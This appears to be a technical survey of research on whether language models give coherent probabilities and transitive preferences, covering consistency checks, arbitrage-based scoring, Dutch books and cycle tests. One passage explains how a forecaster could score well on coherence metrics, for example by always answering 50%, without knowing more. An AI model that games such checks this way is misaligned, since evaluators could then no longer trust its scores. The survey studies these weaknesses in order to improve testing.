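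The residual in this study is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the decomposition. If a model answered 0.40 directly and its other answers implied 0.307, the residual would be −0.41 − (−0.81) = +0.41 (calculated before rounding). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A move from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as a move from 33% to 50%, so Potash limited all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to stop extreme answers from dominating. The ranking of the models was the same when he used percentage points.

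There were four families of items:

- Reports about a claim from one to three sources, like the textile plant, where the unstated factor is whether one source is careful.
- Inspection logs from a faulty machine, where the unstated factor is which of three faults it has.
- Claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each is a conjunction of several smaller claims. The unstated factor is whether a linking claim is true or whether a source is careful.
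- Tables of counts that test cause and effect. In one, technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer and better production line. Of the batteries they charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, but if they had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%.

Every family except the tables had one version that stated every number and another that used words such as "usually". Potash calculated the correct probability for every item so that he could measure accuracy separately from coherence. He left out items with correct answers near 0 or 1 because it is too easy to be coherent on them.

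### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A model may have a nonzero residual because its answers change with the wording, or because its judgments really conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Residuals of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average to zero and look like noise, while +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4 suggest that the model contradicts itself in all three wordings.

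Potash estimated the noise from the variance among each item's three residuals. Averaging three residuals leaves a third of the noise variance, so he squared each item's average residual, took the mean over items, subtracted a third of the noise variance, and took the square root. He calls the result the persistent residual. A coherent but erratic model should score about zero.

Because he asked each wording only once, the noise includes random variation between runs as well as the effect of wording. The three wordings are also very similar, so a residual that persists across them might change under a more thorough rewrite.

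### Results for seven models

The table gives the results in log-odds. The mean residual is the average absolute residual across 90 items in their first wording. The persistent residual and the noise come from 83 checks that Potash repeated in all three wordings. The lean is the average signed residual, which is positive when direct answers are higher on average than the decomposition implies.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Noise | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
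|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
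| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The average gap between the direct answer and the decomposition was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Opus and 6.1 for Haiku. Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek had substantial persistent incoherence of 0.27 to 0.35. GPT-6.1 Sol's was much smaller, though its interval also excluded zero.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so averaging several answers should reduce them. It won't remove Gemini's, which persist when the question is repeated. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few, and those few weigh heavily in the persistent residual because it squares the errors.

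The models made few large errors on the simpler checks. The probabilities they gave to the states of the hidden factor typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. On the cause-and-effect tables, the only large errors were one answer each from DeepSeek and GLM, which gave the rate in the table instead of the rate that would result if everything were treated the same way. When an item stated every number and used no HoVer claim, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055.

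Vague wording alone doesn't explain the larger residuals, because residuals differed widely between two tasks that were both described in words. Gemini's residuals averaged 0.08 on fault diagnosis and 0.64 on the HoVer claims, while Haiku's averaged 0.11 and 0.80.

This is a small study by one author, and the ranking is only approximate. After correction for the number of comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus are both significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the differences between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, and among the other three, are not significant. The 83 repeated checks come from 57 items. Reasoning effort also varied: most models ran at medium, but GLM and DeepSeek had no medium setting and ran at high, and Potash ran Grok at low to save money.

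### Why inconsistent answers are often wrong

For every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

Part of this link follows from arithmetic. Suppose the direct answer is 0.70 and the decomposition gives 0.40. They are 1.25 apart in log-odds, so wherever the truth lies, the two errors add up to at least 1.25, and one of them is at least 0.63. A large residual therefore guarantees a large error in at least one of the two answers. It doesn't guarantee that the direct answer is the wrong one, so the correlations contain some further information. Some of that may reflect difficulty, since items that state every number tend to have both small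 residuals and small errors. A small residual doesn't guarantee small errors, because both answers can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

The residual also doesn't show which answer to trust. On each model's most inconsistent items, the decomposition was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Over all items, it was closer on 39% to 49%, depending on the model. Zhu and Griffiths cite a theorem that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate, but replacing the direct answer with the model's own decomposition is evidently not a reliable way to find it.

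### Reasoning length and conjunctions

Longer reasoning didn't predict greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. This comparison showed no clear relationship between reasoning length and coherence, with correlations from −0.08 to +0.13 and intervals that all included zero. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the study didn't test what happens with reasoning turned off.

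The models also erred in different directions on conjunctions. A HoVer claim is true only if all its smaller claims are, so we would expect a model that overrates conjunctions, as people do in the Linda problem, to give the whole claim a probability higher than the one computed from its smaller claims. Haiku leaned this way by 0.22 on the HoVer items that stated every number, and DeepSeek by 0.19 on the items described in words. Gemini leaned the other way by 0.32 on the items described in words. The human-like pattern that all four models shared in 2024 is therefore not a general property of language models. For most models, the lean was also small compared with the variation between items, so subtracting a fixed amount from the probability of every conjunction would not make the answers coherent.

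## Scoring forecasts by the bets that would exploit them

Potash could calculate the correct answer to every item in his test because he had written the numbers. Nobody can do that for a question about 2035, but a tester can judge a model's forecast today by checking how consistent it is with the model's other forecasts.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking a model's answers for consistency on any task where correct answers are unavailable, including tasks that the model does better than the people checking it. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup but less than a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, the two forecasts contradict each other.

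Chess engines already play far better than people, so the researchers tried the idea on one, Leela Chess Zero. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to who is winning. Yet doing so changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

They also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. Besides testing negations and paraphrases, they checked whether the forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A given B)P(B) = P(B given A)P(A), and monotonicity, which means that forecasts for successive years move only in the direction the quantity can. For example, the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower, so forecasts of it shouldn't either. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

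| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes' rule. But the percentages for different checks aren't comparable, because each check had its own scale. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 reached the 0.2 threshold, while a negation pair had to be off by 0.2.

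Fluri and colleagues then told the models to write down the opposite question first and answer both. This cut GPT-4's strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve. Reducing one kind of contradiction had not made the model more coherent in general, and later attempts had the same problem.

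### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the test and scored all the checks in a common unit. So that they could also measure accuracy, they began with questions about events after the tested models' training data ended, with outcomes already known. They took 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 2,621 from news articles. They used 1,000 of the generated questions to measure accuracy. Articles mostly report things that did happen, so "yes" would usually have been the right answer to these questions. To counter this, the researchers had GPT-4o vary them, for example by replacing Tesla with Ford.

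GPT-4o then expanded the questions into tuples, small groups of logically related questions. A single question A gives the pair "A" and "not A". Two questions, A and B, give the tuple "A", "B", "A and B", and "A or B". Some tuples include conditional questions, such as whether the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives.

Combining questions at random can produce absurd ones, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model therefore rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant for each check.

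A faulty tuple would make a coherent forecaster look incoherent, so another model call rejected any whose questions lacked the intended relation. The instructions for this step included an example of an implication that seems valid but isn't. "At least half the world's population will live in Asia" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the first statement doesn't specify the world's population.

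Most models answered 5,000 tuples, 500 for each of ten checks, with every question in a separate request.

### The profit from a negation pair

Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. Any contradiction would yield unlimited profit if the bettor could trade without limit at fixed prices, so they assume a logarithmic market maker, a trader who raises the price as the bettor buys and lowers it as the bettor sells. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from q to p gains ln p − ln q if the claim turns out true, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it turns out false. Either amount can be negative.

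Suppose a model gives x the probability a and "not x" the probability b. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent. Adding the gains on both claims gives a total profit of

- 2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if x happens
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if x doesn't happen.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit, which is the smaller of the two, is largest when they are equal. This happens when

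p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

Substituting this value into either line gives the arbitrage profit:

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

This matches the formula in the paper's appendix. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the square roots are 0.548 and 0.447, which sum to 0.995, so the profit is about 0.010. The bettor would move the prices to 0.55 and 0.45. If the two answers sum to 1, the square roots are a and 1 − a, which also sum to 1, so the profit is zero.

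Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly what a forecaster loses by giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 have a gap one tenth as large, but the profit is only 0.0001, about one hundredth as much.

The same gap produces a higher inconsistency score when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their score is 0.057. This is reasonable, because the first answer implies a probability of 11% for the second outcome, which is eleven times the 1% given, whereas 60% is only 1.2 times 50%.

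The second measure, the frequentist metric, starts from a forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs. Even with a perfect simulation, its answers would miss the identities slightly by chance. The metric therefore divides the residual by the size of a typical chance miss. For a negation pair it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Answers of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.143, above the threshold of 0.129, while 0.59 and 0.5 score 0.128 and just pass.

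The threshold corresponds to a 99% confidence level for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. The researchers chose 400 to make the two metrics agree on simple cases, rather than estimating it from how much any model's answers vary. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a model's answers conflict more than its randomness would explain.

### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

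The researchers tested eight kinds of model, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, some both with and without written reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

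The table shows the correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score across models. A positive correlation means less coherent models tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What coherence requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
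| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A)P(B given A)P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
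| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)(1 − P(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy best. Negation, the simplest check, correlated positively with accuracy on one set of questions and negatively on the other. The expected-evidence check, the law of total probability that Potash tested, tracked accuracy poorly here, though its correlation on the website questions was 0.77 with the frequentist metric. That metric also gave higher combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.

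These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which use the same underlying model. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Better models may simply be better at both tasks, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. The error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. With so few forecasters, we can't tell whether coherence predicts accuracy better than an exam does.

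The researchers considered o1-mini one of the best reasoning models of the time, but it failed the negation check on 58% of website pairs and 52% of news pairs.

They also built a benchmark of 3,000 tuples of questions about events up to 2028. GPT-4o with written reasoning failed 49% of the negation pairs and 66% of the conditional tuples. The outcomes can't yet leak into training data, though a developer could still train a model to pass the checks.

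### Correcting forecasts to remove the profit

The prices the bettor ends up with are themselves coherent forecasts. Under a logarithmic market maker, the sum of the log-probabilities they assign to what happened is also higher than the sum for the model's original forecasts, whatever the outcome. The guaranteed profit is the smallest possible increase in that sum.

Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates a tuple, asks a base model each question in the tuple, computes the bettor's prices and returns the price for the original question.

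Corrected forecasts can still fail the check. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Using the second answer to correct the first gives 0.55, and using the third to correct the second gives 0.65, so the corrected answers still disagree. Repeating the correction can bring them closer, but applying all ten checks four levels deep would have cost about $2,500 per question, so the researchers tried only a few combinations, all with GPT-4o-mini.

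The table gives their results on the news questions after four rounds of correction.

| Correction | Average profit on the corrected check | Average profit on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
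| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved results on the check it targeted, but didn't reliably improve results on the others. Correcting for negation more than doubled the average profit on the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for expected evidence reduced the average profit on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because it makes the forecast take other questions into account. The researchers didn't consider this clear evidence of a general gain.

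The guarantee applies to the whole tuple, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from it, and that answer can become less accurate. Suppose a user asks about A, and the model assigns 0.8 to A and 0.6 to "not A". The correction changes these to 0.62 and 0.38. If A happens, the squared error on "not A" falls from 0.36 to 0.14, which lowers the total error, but the error on A rises from 0.04 to 0.14.

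### One calculation for a whole set of events

A check on a tuple can only find contradictions inside that tuple. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead search for the most profitable combination of bets on a whole set of events. By de Finetti's theorem, this search finds a profit whenever the probabilities are incoherent, whichever rule of probability they break.

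The tester first lists every outcome that the events can distinguish. For each event i, with stated probability pᵢ, the bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. If outcome j occurs, the profit is

b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stakes, ignoring their signs, can total at most 1. A computer then finds the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve exactly. The difficulty is the number of outcomes, since 30 logically unrelated yes/no questions have more than a billion.

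In the paper's example, a model forecasts a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It assigns a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps a profit of 0.0111.

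Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. It equals the smallest amount x such that the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than x. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent except for rounding, and no coherent set is closer. A profit of 0.002 therefore means that some coherent set of forecasts lies within 0.2 percentage points of every answer. The answers could still be further than that from the truth. The profit also doesn't show how many answers need changing, because it depends only on the largest change.

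Profits from the two papers aren't comparable. Answers of 0.6 and 0.5 to a negation pair yield 0.010 with the logarithmic market maker but 0.05 with this method. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also yield 0.05 with this method. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so models must be tested on the same events for their profits to be comparable, even when this method is used for all of them.

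### What the stock forecasts showed

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events that can be built from these ranges, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025.

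OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, at 0.0021. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199, so on average at least one of its answers had to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking them by accuracy gave a similar order to ranking them by profit (Spearman correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the returns they were forecasting, which could have affected their accuracy.

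In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, its profit rose when the researchers added questions that linked two stocks or several days. With the number of events fixed, sets with an extra equation linking the answers still yielded about 0.001 more profit for two stocks and 0.002 more for two days, so the rise wasn't just due to having more questions.

Changes to the prompt also mattered:

- Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the profit, but telling the model to count these frequencies itself and use them as a starting point raised it considerably.
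- Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it much more.
- Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced the profit, and asking about all 14 events at once brought it almost to zero.
- Averaging five answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit about tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note from the user that their gut feeling was around 70%. The same note came with every question, including questions about opposite events, so a model that moved each answer towards 70% would contradict itself. Mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence. The near-zero result for all 14 events together shows that the model can produce coherent probabilities when it sees the related questions, but people who ask one question at a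 time don't get that benefit.

### Forecasts that change with new evidence

These tests all examine forecasts made at a single time. A forecaster also has to revise its probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026).

The first tests used Dutch-book scenarios based on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The scenarios tested for three kinds of violation: different probabilities for the same event described in two ways, probabilities that don't sum to 1 over all the possibilities, and a lower probability for an event than for another event that implies it. The related questions were asked both in separate chats and in a single chat.

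A model can pass these tests and still learn incorrectly from evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start at 50% each, and an experiment gives a result that has an 80% chance under the first and a 20% chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the first hypothesis should now have a probability of 80%. A model that answers 70% and 30% has coherent probabilities, but it has changed them too little in response to the result.

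Filbry and colleagues measure such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each hypothesis, this multiplies the correct probability by the log of its ratio to the model's probability, and then it sums the results. In this example the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. If the model gave the second hypothesis zero probability, the divergence would be about 2.3, even after the researchers replace the zero with one in a million. They chose a measure that heavily penalizes this error because a scientist who discards a viable hypothesis too early may never return to it.

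Models had to update their probabilities in two settings. One was a game of 20 Questions about animals. The other, ProteinWorld, uses invented protein classes and experiments with random probabilities, so that models can't rely on remembered facts. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they could also approximate answers that have no formula. ProteinWorld supplies the starting probabilities, so success there shows that a model can calculate with given numbers, but forecasting an election also requires finding good starting probabilities.

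### Lowering the score without knowing more

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues, failing only "but", "conditional" and "double conditional". On the news questions, arbitrage profit on these three checks tracked accuracy best, which is a good reason to include them in any test.

In the stock test, a forecaster that never read the past returns could get a perfect score by giving each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4 every day and adding these up for the larger events.

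A model could learn tricks like these if developers trained it to reduce the profit. Paleka and colleagues suggested countering this with an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail. Dragonevskiy's September 2026 preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tries such training on models with up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. During training, an adversary searches for Dutch books against the model's answers, and the model receives a penalty equal to the profit. The adversary can combine only a few claims at a time, because no known method can check large sets for full coherence quickly in every case.

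Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training on text creates some of the incoherence. A body of text might have two authors with recognisable styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question resembles the first author's style and 0.4 when it resembles the second's. A bettor can then buy a ticket on the claim at 0.4, sell one at 0.6, and gain 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

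Dragonevskiy accepts that style in the training text is evidence about who is writing, but argues that a user's choice of wording gives the model no evidence about whether the claim is true. The argument applies most directly to base models, since post-training adds other objectives.

Before training, the adversary could win up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting on negations or on the same claim in different question formats. Training reduced the profit on negations by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term, which penalises probabilities that don't match known answers, prevented this without reducing task accuracy. The method therefore needs some known answers, which a coherence test does not.

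The calibration term alone cut the profit on negations by a factor of about 2.4, while the adversary produced the improvement across question formats. In the 7-billion-parameter model, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model also became nearly certain of its answers on most items. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of this apparent coherence is overconfidence, and reports that the training did not reduce factual errors.

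## Checking pairwise choices for cycles

A simple test of transitivity is to ask a model about every pair in a set of options and look for cycles. But because a model's answers vary between runs, one stray answer can create a cycle. Testers therefore need to know how many cycles stray answers alone would produce.

### How many cycles to expect by chance

A triad (a set of three options) contains three pairs, and a model can answer them in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so a model that answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of triads.

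Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of x, then y, then z, and follows it 90% of the time on each pair. It produces a cycle if it goes against the ranking only on x and z, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. It produces the reverse cycle if it follows the ranking only on x and z, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The model therefore produces cycles in 9% of triads when the tester takes one answer per pair. In general, a model that follows its ranking with probability p on each pair has a cycle rate of p(1 − p).

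If a newer model follows the same ranking 99% of the time, its cycle rate is 1% instead of 9%, even though its ranking is no better ordered. More decisive answers could therefore partly explain the cycle rates below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for large models in 2025.

Asking about each pair only once also makes weak cycles hard to detect. If a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60% of the time, its preferences are cyclic. But its answers will form a cycle in only 28% of triads, barely more than the 25% expected from random answers.

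The score that random answers would get also depends on how a study counts triads. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) scores transitivity as the share of consistent triads, so random answers would score 75%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 as judges. If these rates cover all triads, a judge with a fixed ranking would produce them by following that ranking in about 95%, 86% and 81% of comparisons. But the test treats a triad as untestable when the option shared by the first two comparisons wins both. Leaving those triads out would raise the cycle rate for random answers from a quarter to a third.

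### A consistency framework from 2024

The 2024 framework by Liu and colleagues tests whether a model's judgments are transitive, whether they stay the same when the two items are swapped, and whether they reverse when the question is reversed. For example, a model that picks one of two summaries as better should pick the other when asked which is worse.

To measure transitivity, they drew random sets of five items and counted the sets without a cycle. Five items make ten pairs and 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Only 120 of these fit a ranking, so random answers would avoid a cycle 12% of the time. A model with a fixed ranking would avoid one 55% of the time if 90% of its answers followed the ranking, and 94% of the time if 99% did.

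When ten models judged summaries without written reasoning, they passed the check on 83% to 96% of sets. They did worse on reversed questions, where random answers would score 50% for consistency. Scores there ranged from 49% for Llama 3 8B to 85% for Deepseek-chat-v2.

Position bias may have inflated the transitivity scores. The published algorithm presents each pair in list order. A model that always chose the first item would therefore rank the items in list order and score 100%. Mistral 7B's choices contained no cycles in 95% of sets, but only 60% of its judgments stayed the same when the two items were swapped, and only 51% reversed when the question was reversed.

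Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. Deepseek-chat-v2's transitivity fell from 93% to 79% on summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply different standards each time it reasons. Extra randomness could also lower transitivity, and they found that more transitive models also gave the same answer more often when asked repeatedly.

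They also proposed a training method called REPAIR. It takes people's pairwise judgments, which may contain contradictions, and scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It ranks the items by this score and generates new comparisons that all agree with the ranking. To test the method, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of human judgments about summaries and trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data.

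| Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same after a swap | Reverses with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Judgments with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR plus reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on any judgments, even contradictory ones, produced most of the gain in transitivity. REPAIR, with about twice as many comparisons, added 3.5 percentage points but didn't improve agreement with people. Consistency on reversed questions improved only when the training data included them.

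### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

A better test uses the probability of each choice instead of a single answer. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the model picks x over y, and suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2. There are three versions of transitivity for such probabilities, each stricter than the one before:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** P(x, z) is at least 1/2.
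- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** P(x, z) is at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** P(x, z) is at least the larger of the two.

For example, if the model picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it must pick x over z at least 50% of the time to satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, 70% for the moderate version and 80% for the strong version. Only a violation of the weak version means that the model's usual choices form a cycle.

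The strong version holds if the model has one utility for each option and the choice probability depends only on the gap between two utilities. The gap between x and z is the sum of the gap between x and y and the gap between y and z, so it is at least as large as either.

Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when a model has a single ranking, if some options are harder to judge than others. Suppose a model's estimates of x and y average 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, while its estimate of z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If the estimates are normally distributed and independent, the model picks x over y 92% of the time, y over z 63% and x over z 74%. These rates satisfy the moderate version but not the strong one, because 74% is above 63% but below 92%. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the standard deviation to differ between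 options.

### One noisy ranking or several

Another possibility is that the model switches between several rankings. Suppose it uses each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy a third of the time. It then picks x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. Each ranking is transitive, but the model's usual choices form a cycle. Three voters with these rankings can produce the same cycle when they decide by majority.

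Not every set of probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so a mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, checking this for every ordered triple is enough. For more options, a computer can check whether some weighting of all the possible rankings reproduces the probabilities.

A model can pass either test and fail the other. If it always picks x over y and y over z but picks x over z only half the time, it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but the left side of the inequality is 1.5, so no mixture of rankings fits its choices. The choices in the three-ranking example above do fit a mixture of rankings but violate weak stochastic transitivity.

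### Llama models choosing between gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, February 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 for both weak stochastic transitivity and mixtures of rankings. Five were base models and five were the chat or instruct models built on them.

They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, three of them from a 1969 study by Amos Tversky. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the probability rising and the prize falling at each step. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to choose the higher probability when the gambles were far apart, which would create a cycle. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober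 reconsidered his data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individual people.

The researchers presented the gambles in six formats and ran every question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total. They limited each answer to a single token and pooled the answers from the two orders of each pair. They then used Bayes factors to compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, one requiring transitivity and the other allowing any choice probabilities. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as a violation of transitivity and one above 3.16 as substantial evidence for it.

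Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors showed a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning contributed to the violations, but they couldn't establish the cause.

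The base models' clean record doesn't show that they had orderly preferences. Their answers consistently supported the mixture more than the other kind of transitivity, as random answers would. If a model chose each gamble in every pair half the time, the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1, because the answers wouldn't favour any direction of preference. Only about 5% of possible choice probabilities for five options fit a mixture, so its Bayes factor can reach about 20. Answers near 50% would bring it close to that, as would the pooled answers of a model that always picked "Gamble 1".

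### Moral choices and the effect of pooling

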